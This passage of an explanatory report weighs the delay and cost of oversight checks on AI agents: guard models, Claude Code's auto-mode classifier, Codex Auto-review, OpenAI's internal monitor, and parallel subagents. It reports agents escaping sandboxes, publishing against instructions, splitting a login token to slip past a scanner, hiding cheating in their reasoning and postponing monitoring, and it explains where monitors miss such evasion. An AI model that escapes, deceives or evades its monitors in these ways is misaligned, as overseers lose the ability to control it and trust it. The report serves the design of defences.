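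A safer method keeps the most recent text in a buffer and rewrites it if the guard model flags it. The Qwen team tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, using a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. The share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent with reasoning off, and from 43.8 to 72.0 percent with it on. Rewriting added an average of 70 tokens to the wait with reasoning off and 101 with it on, or 0.9 and 1.3 seconds at 80 tokens per second. Filling the 40-token buffer would take another half second. Harmless requests should rarely need rewriting, so most users would notice only the buffer's delay.

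This method still releases text before the guard has seen the whole reply. The guard can't retract a sentence that has left the buffer, even if the next paragraph makes its purpose clear.

### The default in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose between speed and protection. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check on the user's input runs in parallel with the agent by default, which minimises latency. If the input fails the check, the agent may already have used tokens or run tools. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait for the check to finish.

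Waiting for the guard's verdict before starting the agent saves money, because the developer doesn't pay for work on requests that the guard rejects, but it delays the requests that pass. OpenAI chose the faster setting, which runs the guard and the agent in parallel, as the default. Its *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when lower latency matters more than avoiding wasted work.

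The risk of running a guard in parallel with the agent, which is the default, depends on the guard's speed. If the agent needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and another 0.5 to write a 40-token tool call, no tool can run during the first second. A 0.3-second guard will normally finish before then, so running it in parallel adds almost no risk. A guard that reasons for 5.5 seconds gives the agent time to send an email or delete a file before its output is judged.

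The toolkit's output checks run on the agent's final output, so a developer who streams a reply before the check finishes may have to withdraw it. In a system with several agents, input checks cover only the first agent and output checks cover only the one that writes the final answer, so anything in between needs separate checks.

### Voice products

Spoken conversation may leave only about half a second of the two-second budget for a blocking check. On Wizwand's average figures, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard-Gen both fit within that half second. Even if both the first token and the later ones were as slow as the slowest 5 percent, the two models would still fit, at about 0.35 and 0.48 seconds. AgentDoG's 5.5 seconds alone would exceed even the four-second limit.

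The time budget is tight only at the start of each turn, because models write much faster than people talk. A 100-token reply takes 1.25 seconds to write at 80 tokens per second but about 30 seconds to say. If a fast guard approves the first 20-token sentence, a slower guard has about six seconds to check the next one while the first plays. A developer could use a reasoning guard on everything after the opening sentence if the product writes text before converting it to speech. If a model generates sound directly, the guard has to judge the audio or wait for a transcript.

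Checking sentence by sentence has the same weakness as streaming, because the guard approves the opening of a reply before it can check the ending. Mistakes are also harder to undo in speech than in a text chat. A voice assistant can only stop talking once it has said something wrong, whereas a chat product can delete a paragraph from the screen before the user reaches it.

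## Checks that hold back an agent's actions

An agent that has emailed a customer list to the wrong address can't get the list back, so checking an action like that is of little use once the agent has taken it.

### When a verdict comes too late

Some actions leave plenty of time for review. If an agent damages a source file and the project keeps earlier versions, a reviewer can restore the old text the next day. If the agent deletes a database whose latest backup is a week old, the project loses a week of data. Publishing a password is worse, because removing the page doesn't remove copies that have already been made.

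OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case from that year. An internal model found a better way to train a small language model for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request (a public proposal to change the code). The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

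The leak did little harm because it exposed only a training technique. Closing the page did not undo the leak, and would not have done so if the page had contained customers' passwords. A concurrent check had an hour to notice the agent's search for a way out, but opening a pull request takes a single command, so a check on that step had to come before it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more serious examples from the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised.

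### The sum for added delay

Besides the wait for each verdict, a blocking check costs an agent time whenever it stops a harmless action. If the checks run one after another, then

added time = N · s · (t + f·r)

N is the number of actions, s is the share the developer checks, t is the time each check takes, f is the share of checked actions that are wrongly blocked, and r is the time lost to each false alarm.

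Suppose a two-second check runs on each of 300 actions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of them. If the agent tries another route after a block, it needs one more model call of 7.5 seconds and one more two-second check, so r is 9.5 seconds. If it has to wait ten minutes for a person, r is 600 seconds.

| Share of actions checked | Agent finds another route | Agent waits ten minutes for a person |
|---|---|---|
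| All | 10.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| One in ten | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

Checking fewer actions shortens the delay in every case, but a faster check helps much less when people have to resolve the false alarms. In the 40-minute case, an instant check would still leave 30 minutes of waiting.

### People as approvers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. A user at the keyboard may answer in a few seconds, but if the prompt appears at 10 p.m. and the user returns at 7 a.m., one approval takes nine hours. Human approval is therefore the slowest blocking check in common use, and its duration is the hardest to predict.

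Asking a user for permission uses no tokens, but many users avoid these prompts anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had, by June, written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. Users may be avoiding the interruption as well as the wait, and the two are hard to separate, but cheaper tokens would reduce neither.

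Anthropic first reported that users who keep the permission prompts accept 93 percent of them, and later reported 97 percent. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

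The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline means that adding prompts can weaken the check as well as slow the agent down.

People seem to read more carefully when they are asked to approve more at once. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Approving a plan also means the agent waits once instead of dozens of times, though it may later depart from the plan.

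### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check. It aims to spend as little time as possible on actions that are unlikely to do lasting damage:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that permits every Python command.
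2. The agent can also create and edit files inside the project folder without a check.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier. In the version Anthropic described first, this was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answers with a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If that answer is "block", the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
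5. If the second answer is also "block", the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

Anthropic gives delay as a reason for the second rule, since routine coding then doesn't have to wait for the classifier. It adds that users can review these edits later through version control, the software that records each change to a project. The agent could still write a harmful script into the project unchecked, but if it then tries to run the script, the classifier examines the contents. This limits the risk of the exemption, because users can reverse an edit but may not be able to reverse the effects of running a script.

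The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out tool output keeps hostile instructions in web pages and files away from the classifier and shortens its prompt. But without that output, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a name or number. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

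Delegation adds two checks to the critical path. When the agent hands work to a subagent, the classifier checks the assignment before the subagent receives it, because inside the subagent's session the assignment would look like a request from the user. The classifier checks again before the results come back, reading the subagent's whole list of actions. The first check can block the assignment, while the second only attaches a warning to the results.

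### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With reasoning on flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

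The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the one-token stage has flagged, so it can clear an action but can't catch one that the one-token stage missed. It removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also releases about a ninth of the overeager actions that the one-token stage had correctly stopped.

The 17 percent figure represents about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic kept the set small because each case required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session.

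Anthropic doesn't publish how long either stage takes, but the earlier worked example gives a rough estimate. Reading a 50,000-token prompt and answering with one token takes about 1.2 seconds, and adding 500 tokens of reasoning raises the total to about 7.5 seconds. Suppose 100 actions reach the classifier, it raises false alarms at the same rate as in the test, and each false alarm leads to one more call to the agent and one more check.

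| Procedure | Waiting for verdicts | Lost to false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer only | 120 s | 74 s | 194 s |
| Reasoning on the 8.5 flagged actions | 184 s | 4 s | 188 s |
| Reasoning on all 100 | 750 s | not known | at least 750 s |

The cascade takes about a quarter as long as reasoning on every action. It is also about as fast as the one-token check alone, because the reasoning adds about as much time as it saves in retries. The caching Anthropic describes should shorten the second stage a little further, since almost all of its prompt is the same as the first stage's.

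Removing the reasoning stage would therefore catch more overeager actions at roughly the same speed, but false alarms would halt long sessions sooner. An agent has to wait for a person after 20 blocks. It reaches that limit after about 235 checked actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4 percent.

More reasoning time might not help with the misses either. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses are errors of judgement, so a faster model with the same judgement would repeat them.

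Whether auto mode's 17 percent miss rate is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, and arguably a step backward for people who check every command carefully. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests the second group is small. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that they approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

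Data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model did the grading.

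On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A week before the August change, the company stopped charging subscribers for the tokens that the classifier uses. Anthropic now covers the cost of that computation, but subscribers still wait just as long before each checked command.

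Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and finished three pull requests. If the agent had needed manual approval, it could have stopped at the first prompt.

Vorwerck also reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

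### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes a different route to the same saving. It runs inside a sandbox, and only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary need approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how a second Codex agent now gives or refuses that approval in place of the user. They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

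| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Trębacz and colleagues don't report how long each review takes. At an assumed 5 seconds each, the 720 reviews would take an hour in total, and reviewing all 10,000 actions would take almost 14 hours. Both totals are spread over many sessions, which can run in parallel, but reviewing every action would still make each user wait about 14 times as long for reviews.

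Reviewing everything would also need about 14 times as many model calls, so we can't tell from the saving alone whether OpenAI cared more about time or money. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security" compared with giving the agent full access and no reviewer. It is much faster than manual approval, since it reduces 720 interruptions to three. Those three may still account for most of the waiting. If the user takes 20 minutes to respond to each, they already add as much delay as all 720 reviews.

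The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to try to run outside code or send data away. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic collected its overeager actions from real sessions.

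On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1 percent. The benchmark counts a run as a success if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it. That is reasonable for a system that reviews whole sessions, but it can overstate how well a blocking check works, because a rejection does little good if it comes one step after the agent has sent the data out.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, and can look up missing context without changing anything. Each look-up adds a dependent step before the verdict, though OpenAI says the reviewer rarely makes one. If a review takes too long, Codex reports a timeout to the agent rather than a denial, because slowness isn't evidence that the action is unsafe.

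OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first. They can let the agent write in a particular extra folder, or allow a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes some of its own settings, which let Codex view pull requests outside the sandbox without asking and connect to approved internet addresses, but require approval for unfamiliar ones. Such rules take almost no time to apply because they don't involve a model. A rule allowing every Python command would avoid even more reviews, but it would remove most of the boundary that the reviewer protects.

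### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

A reviewer at the boundary judges one action at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over many. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a command because it contained a login token. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled it when the program ran. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider what the agent is working toward over a whole sequence of actions.

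In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. OpenAI said it eventually aimed to check actions before they run. By July, a version for long-running agents had become a concurrent check that could pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

The system has since become a cascade of four layers, followed by human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, internal Codex traffic goes straight to the reviewer. For other traffic, the probes pass on anything suspicious, along with a random 5 percent of what looks harmless. Without such a sample, the slow stages of any cascade would never check what the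 fast one clears.

The reviewer examines Codex sessions at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back to the user, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. Turns can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. At 7.5 seconds a step, an agent takes 240 steps in that time. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research tested an earlier version and found that an agent could postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they found.

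So the October system still didn't check every action before it ran. Auto-review does some of that checking, and OpenAI requires it for all internal use of Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). It checks actions at the boundary before they run, and the slower monitor covers the rest of the session.

After an alarm, a person or an automated system still has to stop the agent. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that up to 35 seconds can pass between the instruction to stop and the end of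 the model's output, because the service uses a cache to help it handle a large number of requests. OpenAI is working to remove that delay.

With those three delays in a row, an agent would have about 18 and a half minutes, enough for roughly 150 steps. The cut-off takes only 3 percent of that time, so making it instant would help little unless detection also gets faster. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of frontier models, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has switched off these alerts for internal Codex traffic.

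An alert that takes 30 minutes can still be early enough if the harm develops slowly. OpenAI used its current monitor to replay records of an incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That alert would have come too late to stop the agents from publishing a file in the first minute.

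### Why the full monitor doesn't hold every action

Cost is a weak explanation for the late verdicts, as it was for the monitor on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI pays for the verdicts whether they arrive early or late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of a newly expanded monitoring system for research and training at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored.

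Delay is a better explanation, but only a partial one. GPT-5.6 Sol can read 850,000 tokens of logs in about 18 seconds, so most of a 30-minute interval comes from the schedule, which OpenAI can change without faster models. However, an 18-second check before every action would still add an hour and a half to a 300-step run.

Some evidence also doesn't exist yet when an action starts. The first half of a split token looks like an ordinary string, and a blocking check can't wait for the second half without stopping the agent. Even an instant, free monitor would therefore need to look back over the session.

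OpenAI has seen models continue to cheat on tasks while hiding this in their reasoning. When its monitor flags a sample during training, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged so that the model doesn't learn to avoid detection. According to NDTV Profit, this also lets training continue while investigations finish.

Other laboratories also rely on late review. According to Diario TI, Anthropic used weaker models to review transcripts of internal use after the fact and, for part of the traffic, reviewed only a 0.2 percent sample. These sessions had already finished, so the reason for sampling can't have been delay and was more likely cost or engineering effort. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, quote Google DeepMind's expectation that overseeing its internal agents will take "increasingly costly measures". They also mention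 an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. A review 30 minutes after the end of a session would be an improvement, but the data would already have been exposed.

### Reversibility in place of speed

A check can finish after the agent acts if the developer can restore the state from before the action. The developer must keep that state until the check finishes, and the action's effects must stay somewhere the developer controls.

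Suppose a system takes a snapshot, a complete copy of the agent's working environment, every ten minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to reach a verdict. The last clean snapshot may be up to ten minutes older than the bad action, so restoring it discards up to 40 minutes of work. If one run in 20 needs a restore, the average loss is at most two minutes per run. By comparison, a two-second blocking check on each of 300 actions adds ten minutes to every run.

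Version control does the same for text files, with less loss, because a reviewer can reverse one change and keep the others. It protects only what the agent or user has saved to it. The common command `git reset --hard` discards every unsaved change to tracked files. Anthropic's classifier now receives the current state of the repository before such a command runs, so it can check what would be lost. This lookup is quick and could prevent a false alarm when there are no unsaved changes.

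Neither method covers effects outside the machine. Restoring a snapshot doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. A sandbox without internet access prevents those effects, but then the agent can't do work that needs them. A developer can also hold outgoing messages in a queue while the agent works on something else, which delays the agent only if its next step needs a reply.

The companies in Vorwerck's account apply extra checks to similar kinds of actions, those that affect other people or live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each command by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a platform manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

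Anthropic likewise recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Requiring human approval for only a few such actions keeps delays short and may limit fatigue. But even early in their sessions, testers in Anthropic's study approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so reviewers still need to read carefully when prompts are rare. For irreversible actions, developers may do better to require both the automated check and human approval, even though each adds a delay.

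## Running oversight steps in parallel

Running oversight steps in parallel reduces the agent's wait from the sum of their times to the time of the slowest step. If an automated check takes five seconds and a person takes 20 minutes to approve the same action, starting both at once rather than running the check first saves only five seconds, and the person also has to review actions that the check would have blocked. Parallel execution saves much more when several steps take similar amounts of time and none needs another's result.

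### Independent checks and votes

Running three guard models in parallel cuts their total time from 0.9 seconds to 0.3 if each takes 0.3 seconds. The saving would be much smaller for Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard-Gen and AgentDoG. Based on Wizwand's averages, they would take about 5.9 seconds one after another and 5.5 in parallel, because AgentDoG alone takes 5.5.

NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* shows how to run a content-safety model and a model that detects off-topic requests at the same time. NVIDIA recommends this for independent checks that spend most of their time waiting for an outside service, such as a remote model. Checks that compete for the same processor may be no faster in parallel. Checks that alter the message should run in order. If one check deletes names from a message while another reads it, the second check's result depends on whether it reads the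 message before or after the deletion.

Several specialised agents can also answer different questions about one text, with a final agent combining their answers. OpenAI suggests this pattern in a guide for content moderation, among other uses. The final agent has to wait for all the others, so the critical path has two calls however many agents there are. Letting a model choose which agents to run adds a planning call at the start, so OpenAI suggests using fixed code instead where latency matters most.

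Judges can also run in parallel and vote. If five judges are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99 percent of the time, in about the time one judge needs. Lower token prices help by making it cheaper to increase width, the number of steps that run at once. Five verdicts of 500 tokens each cost 10 cents to write at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price, and would cost 1 cent after a tenfold price cut. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all five misread the same 8 percent of cases, a vote among them can be right at most 92 percent of the time.

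Splitting a judgement by criterion can make it worse. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an attempt to grade research reports with several judges, on criteria such as factual accuracy and source quality. A single call that scored every criterion was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgement. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison.

### Anthropic's research agents

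The reports came from Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents, which search at the same time, and each subagent uses three or more tools at once. Anthropic says that running the subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex queries, but it doesn't publish the typical saving.

The method suits questions with many separate parts. When asked to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the subagents found the correct answers, while a single agent that ran its searches in order failed. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems with several agents used about 15 times as many, so saving time took nearly four times as many tokens as using a single agent.

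Anthropic says the bottleneck is agents waiting for each other. The lead agent can't continue until every subagent in a group has finished, so one slow search can hold up everything. It also can't redirect a subagent that has gone wrong. Another agent can add the citations only after the research is complete. Anthropic expected that letting agents run without waiting for each other would save more time but make it harder to keep their results consistent.

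### Training on critical steps

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide for itself when to split a task. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls the result an agent swarm, in which a main agent creates subagents and gives each a part of the work. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed while training the main agent, which made it easier to tell good coordination by the main agent from good work by the subagents.

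Two opposite failures made the training difficult. In serial collapse, the main agent does everything itself. In spurious parallelism, it starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. Moonshot used a reward with three terms:

reward = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards starting subagents, the second rewards finishing subtasks, and the third rewards success at the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the model gets no reward just for starting subagents.

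Moonshot also limited each run by its critical steps instead of its total steps. For a run with several stages,

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

Suppose the main agent takes ten steps and, in one stage, starts four subagents in parallel that need 20, 20, 20 and 60 steps. The run has 130 steps in total but only 70 critical steps. Adding a fifth subagent with a short task would leave the critical steps at 70. Dividing the 60-step task into three independent parts of 20, run in parallel, would lower them to 30 without changing the original total.

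On WideSearch, a test of collecting information from many sources, the swarm reached a score of 30 percent in about a third of a single agent's time and 70 percent in less than a quarter. Between those two targets, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to over 7 times a fixed baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times the baseline. The swarm's final score was also higher, at 79.0 compared with 72.7.

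It isn't clear that anyone measured those speed-ups in wall-clock time. The technical report presents them as execution time, but the announcement on Kimi's website describes a 3- to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps, "translating to" an up to 4.5-fold reduction in time. It also mentions an 80 percent cut in running time in internal tests, which it doesn't describe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not disclosed enough for others to reproduce the training.

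The number of steps can be a poor guide to elapsed time, since one step may be a quick search and another a ten-minute test. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains similar research agents, uses critical steps to describe their behaviour but leaves them out of the reward. It warns that its speed-up ratio does not account for slow tools, communication or competition for machines, and that redundant subagents can inflate the ratio.

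*SwarmBench* (2026) comes closer to clock time with a measure called parallelism gain:

parallelism gain = (total time of all model calls + total time of all tool calls) / clock time of the run

A gain of 3 can mean that three agents finished the job in a third of the time, or that they did three times as much work and finished no sooner. The only way to distinguish these is to compare the result with a single agent's on the same task.

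### Parallel reasoning within one answer

A model can also split its own reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), the model writes a command that starts several child threads, each with access only to the text the parent thread passes to it. The parent continues once the children return their results.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen model to work in a similar way on mathematics. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus for speed:

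bonus = min(0.5 · (1 − L_longest / L_total), 0.2)

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and L_longest is the number on its longest path. If the longest path contains 70 percent of the tokens, the bonus is 0.15. Only correct answers earn the bonus.

Across six mathematics tests, the trained model averaged 71.9 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for the sequential version. The longest path shrank by a factor of 1.14 to 1.53, depending on the test. These gains are modest for a system designed for operators with plenty of spare computing power. Either the model missed many chances to work in parallel, or most steps in these solutions depended on earlier ones.

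### Coding agents that got slower

The gains on WideSearch don't carry over to programming. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with subagents allowed and once without. The table gives average minutes per task on four of their benchmarks, without and with subagents.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
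| SWE-bench Verified | 4.5 → 5.1 | 17.5 → 27.8 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| RepoZero | 6.3 → 7.2 | 29.0 → 39.3 | 17.1 → 19.3 |
| NL2Repo | 9.4 → 9.9 | 34.3 → 39.0 | 18.4 → 24.4 |
| ProgramBench | 23.4 → 24.9 | 38.7 → 38.9 | 40.1 → 39.9 |

With subagents, eleven of the twelve average run times rose. The other fell by 12 seconds, and most of those runs reached a 40-minute limit. Token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents. The share of NL2Repo tasks that Codex completed rose from 34.6 to 57.7 percent, but Claude Code's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 83 to 59 percent.

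Some of the benefit of subagents has little to do with parallel work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports gains of about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly chosen tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Gains were larger on hard tasks, but often mainly because a single agent stopped checking too soon. On one task, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47 percent of the hidden tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. The lone agent passed 75 percent when given one additional sentence telling it to examine the original program thoroughly first.

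These systems do tasks and don't oversee other systems, so any conclusion about oversight is an inference. Searching 2,000 unrelated contracts for a forbidden clause resembles WideSearch, and should speed up well when split among agents. Judging whether a large change to a program is safe resembles the coding tasks, because the meaning of one part depends on the others. A developer who splits such a review among agents may pay more and wait longer.

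### Waiting for the slowest branch

The 106-call tree takes 35 seconds even with unlimited machines, as expected from Amdahl's law, and a single slow answer can make it take longer.

*The Tail at Scale* (Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, 2013) gives the standard illustration of how a delay that is rare for one call becomes usual for a whole request. If each call has a 1 percent chance of being slow and a request needs 100 calls, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The last column of the table below shows the effect of sending every call twice and using whichever copy finishes first.

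| Calls at once | Chance of waiting for a slow call | With every call sent twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |

A developer can also use cheap tokens to send each call twice, and can save most of the extra cost by sending the second copy only when the first is late. The calculation assumes the copies are slow for unrelated reasons, such as a busy machine. If a call is slow because its question needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the second copy will probably be slow too.

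Alternatively, the system can continue without the last few results. This does little harm when 100 judges vote on the same question, but it is dangerous when each checker reads a different document, because the missing verdict may be the one that would have flagged a problem. An attacker could even write a document that makes its checker reason for a long time, hoping the system will continue without that checker's verdict.

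Li and colleagues describe a run that reached its time limit while the main agent was waiting for all its subagents to finish. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them. Two had reported back by minute 27, but the main agent did nothing with their results while it waited for the other 18, which were still running at the deadline. It never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

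Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, reduced the time agents spend waiting by replacing the main agent with a shared list of jobs and a shared log of findings. Each agent takes the next open job and publishes what it learns as soon as it is usable. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for subagents, while agents with the shared log waited 2 percent of the time and finished 5.5 times faster. Across ten long tasks, two such agents averaged 65 minutes and 93 percent accuracy, compared with 131 minutes and 82 percent for an ordinary Claude Code agent, at a slightly lower cost.

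Four agents were faster still, but 3 to 4 points less accurate than two, partly because an error in one shared result could spread to several solutions. This would be a bigger problem for a group of overseers, because sharing findings would make their errors less independent.

### Branches that needed each other

Splitting can also go wrong when no branch is especially slow. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports an October experiment on tree-shaped data, such as a list of planets, each with its own entries. A small Qwen model on a laptop wrote the branches either in order or in parallel. In parallel, it wrote each branch without access to the others.

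Parallel writing was slower than sequential writing on five of the six tasks and equally fast on the sixth. Writing the planets data took 2.02 seconds instead of 0.84, and Earth's entries ended up under Venus. One reply appeared twice in a discussion thread. Writing a menu took 35 seconds instead of 0.39 because the branches invented 1,168 entries. The data format allowed each branch to take any valid form, but a sensible choice for one branch depended on what the others contained.

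A larger model might make fewer of these mistakes, and a data-centre chip would handle parallel branches more efficiently than a laptop, but neither would supply the missing information. An overseer who gives each command in an agent's session to a separate checker has the same problem. If the agent splits a login token between two commands, as one of OpenAI's models did, neither checker sees the whole token.

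Writing down the shared decisions before the branches start can help. In SquidAgent, the main agent first sets out common names, formats and assumptions, and each worker starts with a copy of the main agent's conversation. Lin and colleagues report that this system was on average 2.6 times faster than Claude Code on nine tasks. Writing the decisions down adds one sequential step. It also covers only the dependencies someone noticed in advance, which is a weakness when the overseer is looking for a plan that an agent has tried to hide.

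### Starting before the answer is known

Two dependent steps can overlap through speculative execution. The system guesses the result of the first step, starts the second using that guess, and discards the second step's work if the guess was wrong.

One possibility is to guess the agent's next action. While a large model is still deciding what to do, a small, fast one predicts the command and starts it. The average time saved per step is

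saving = q · min(m, u)

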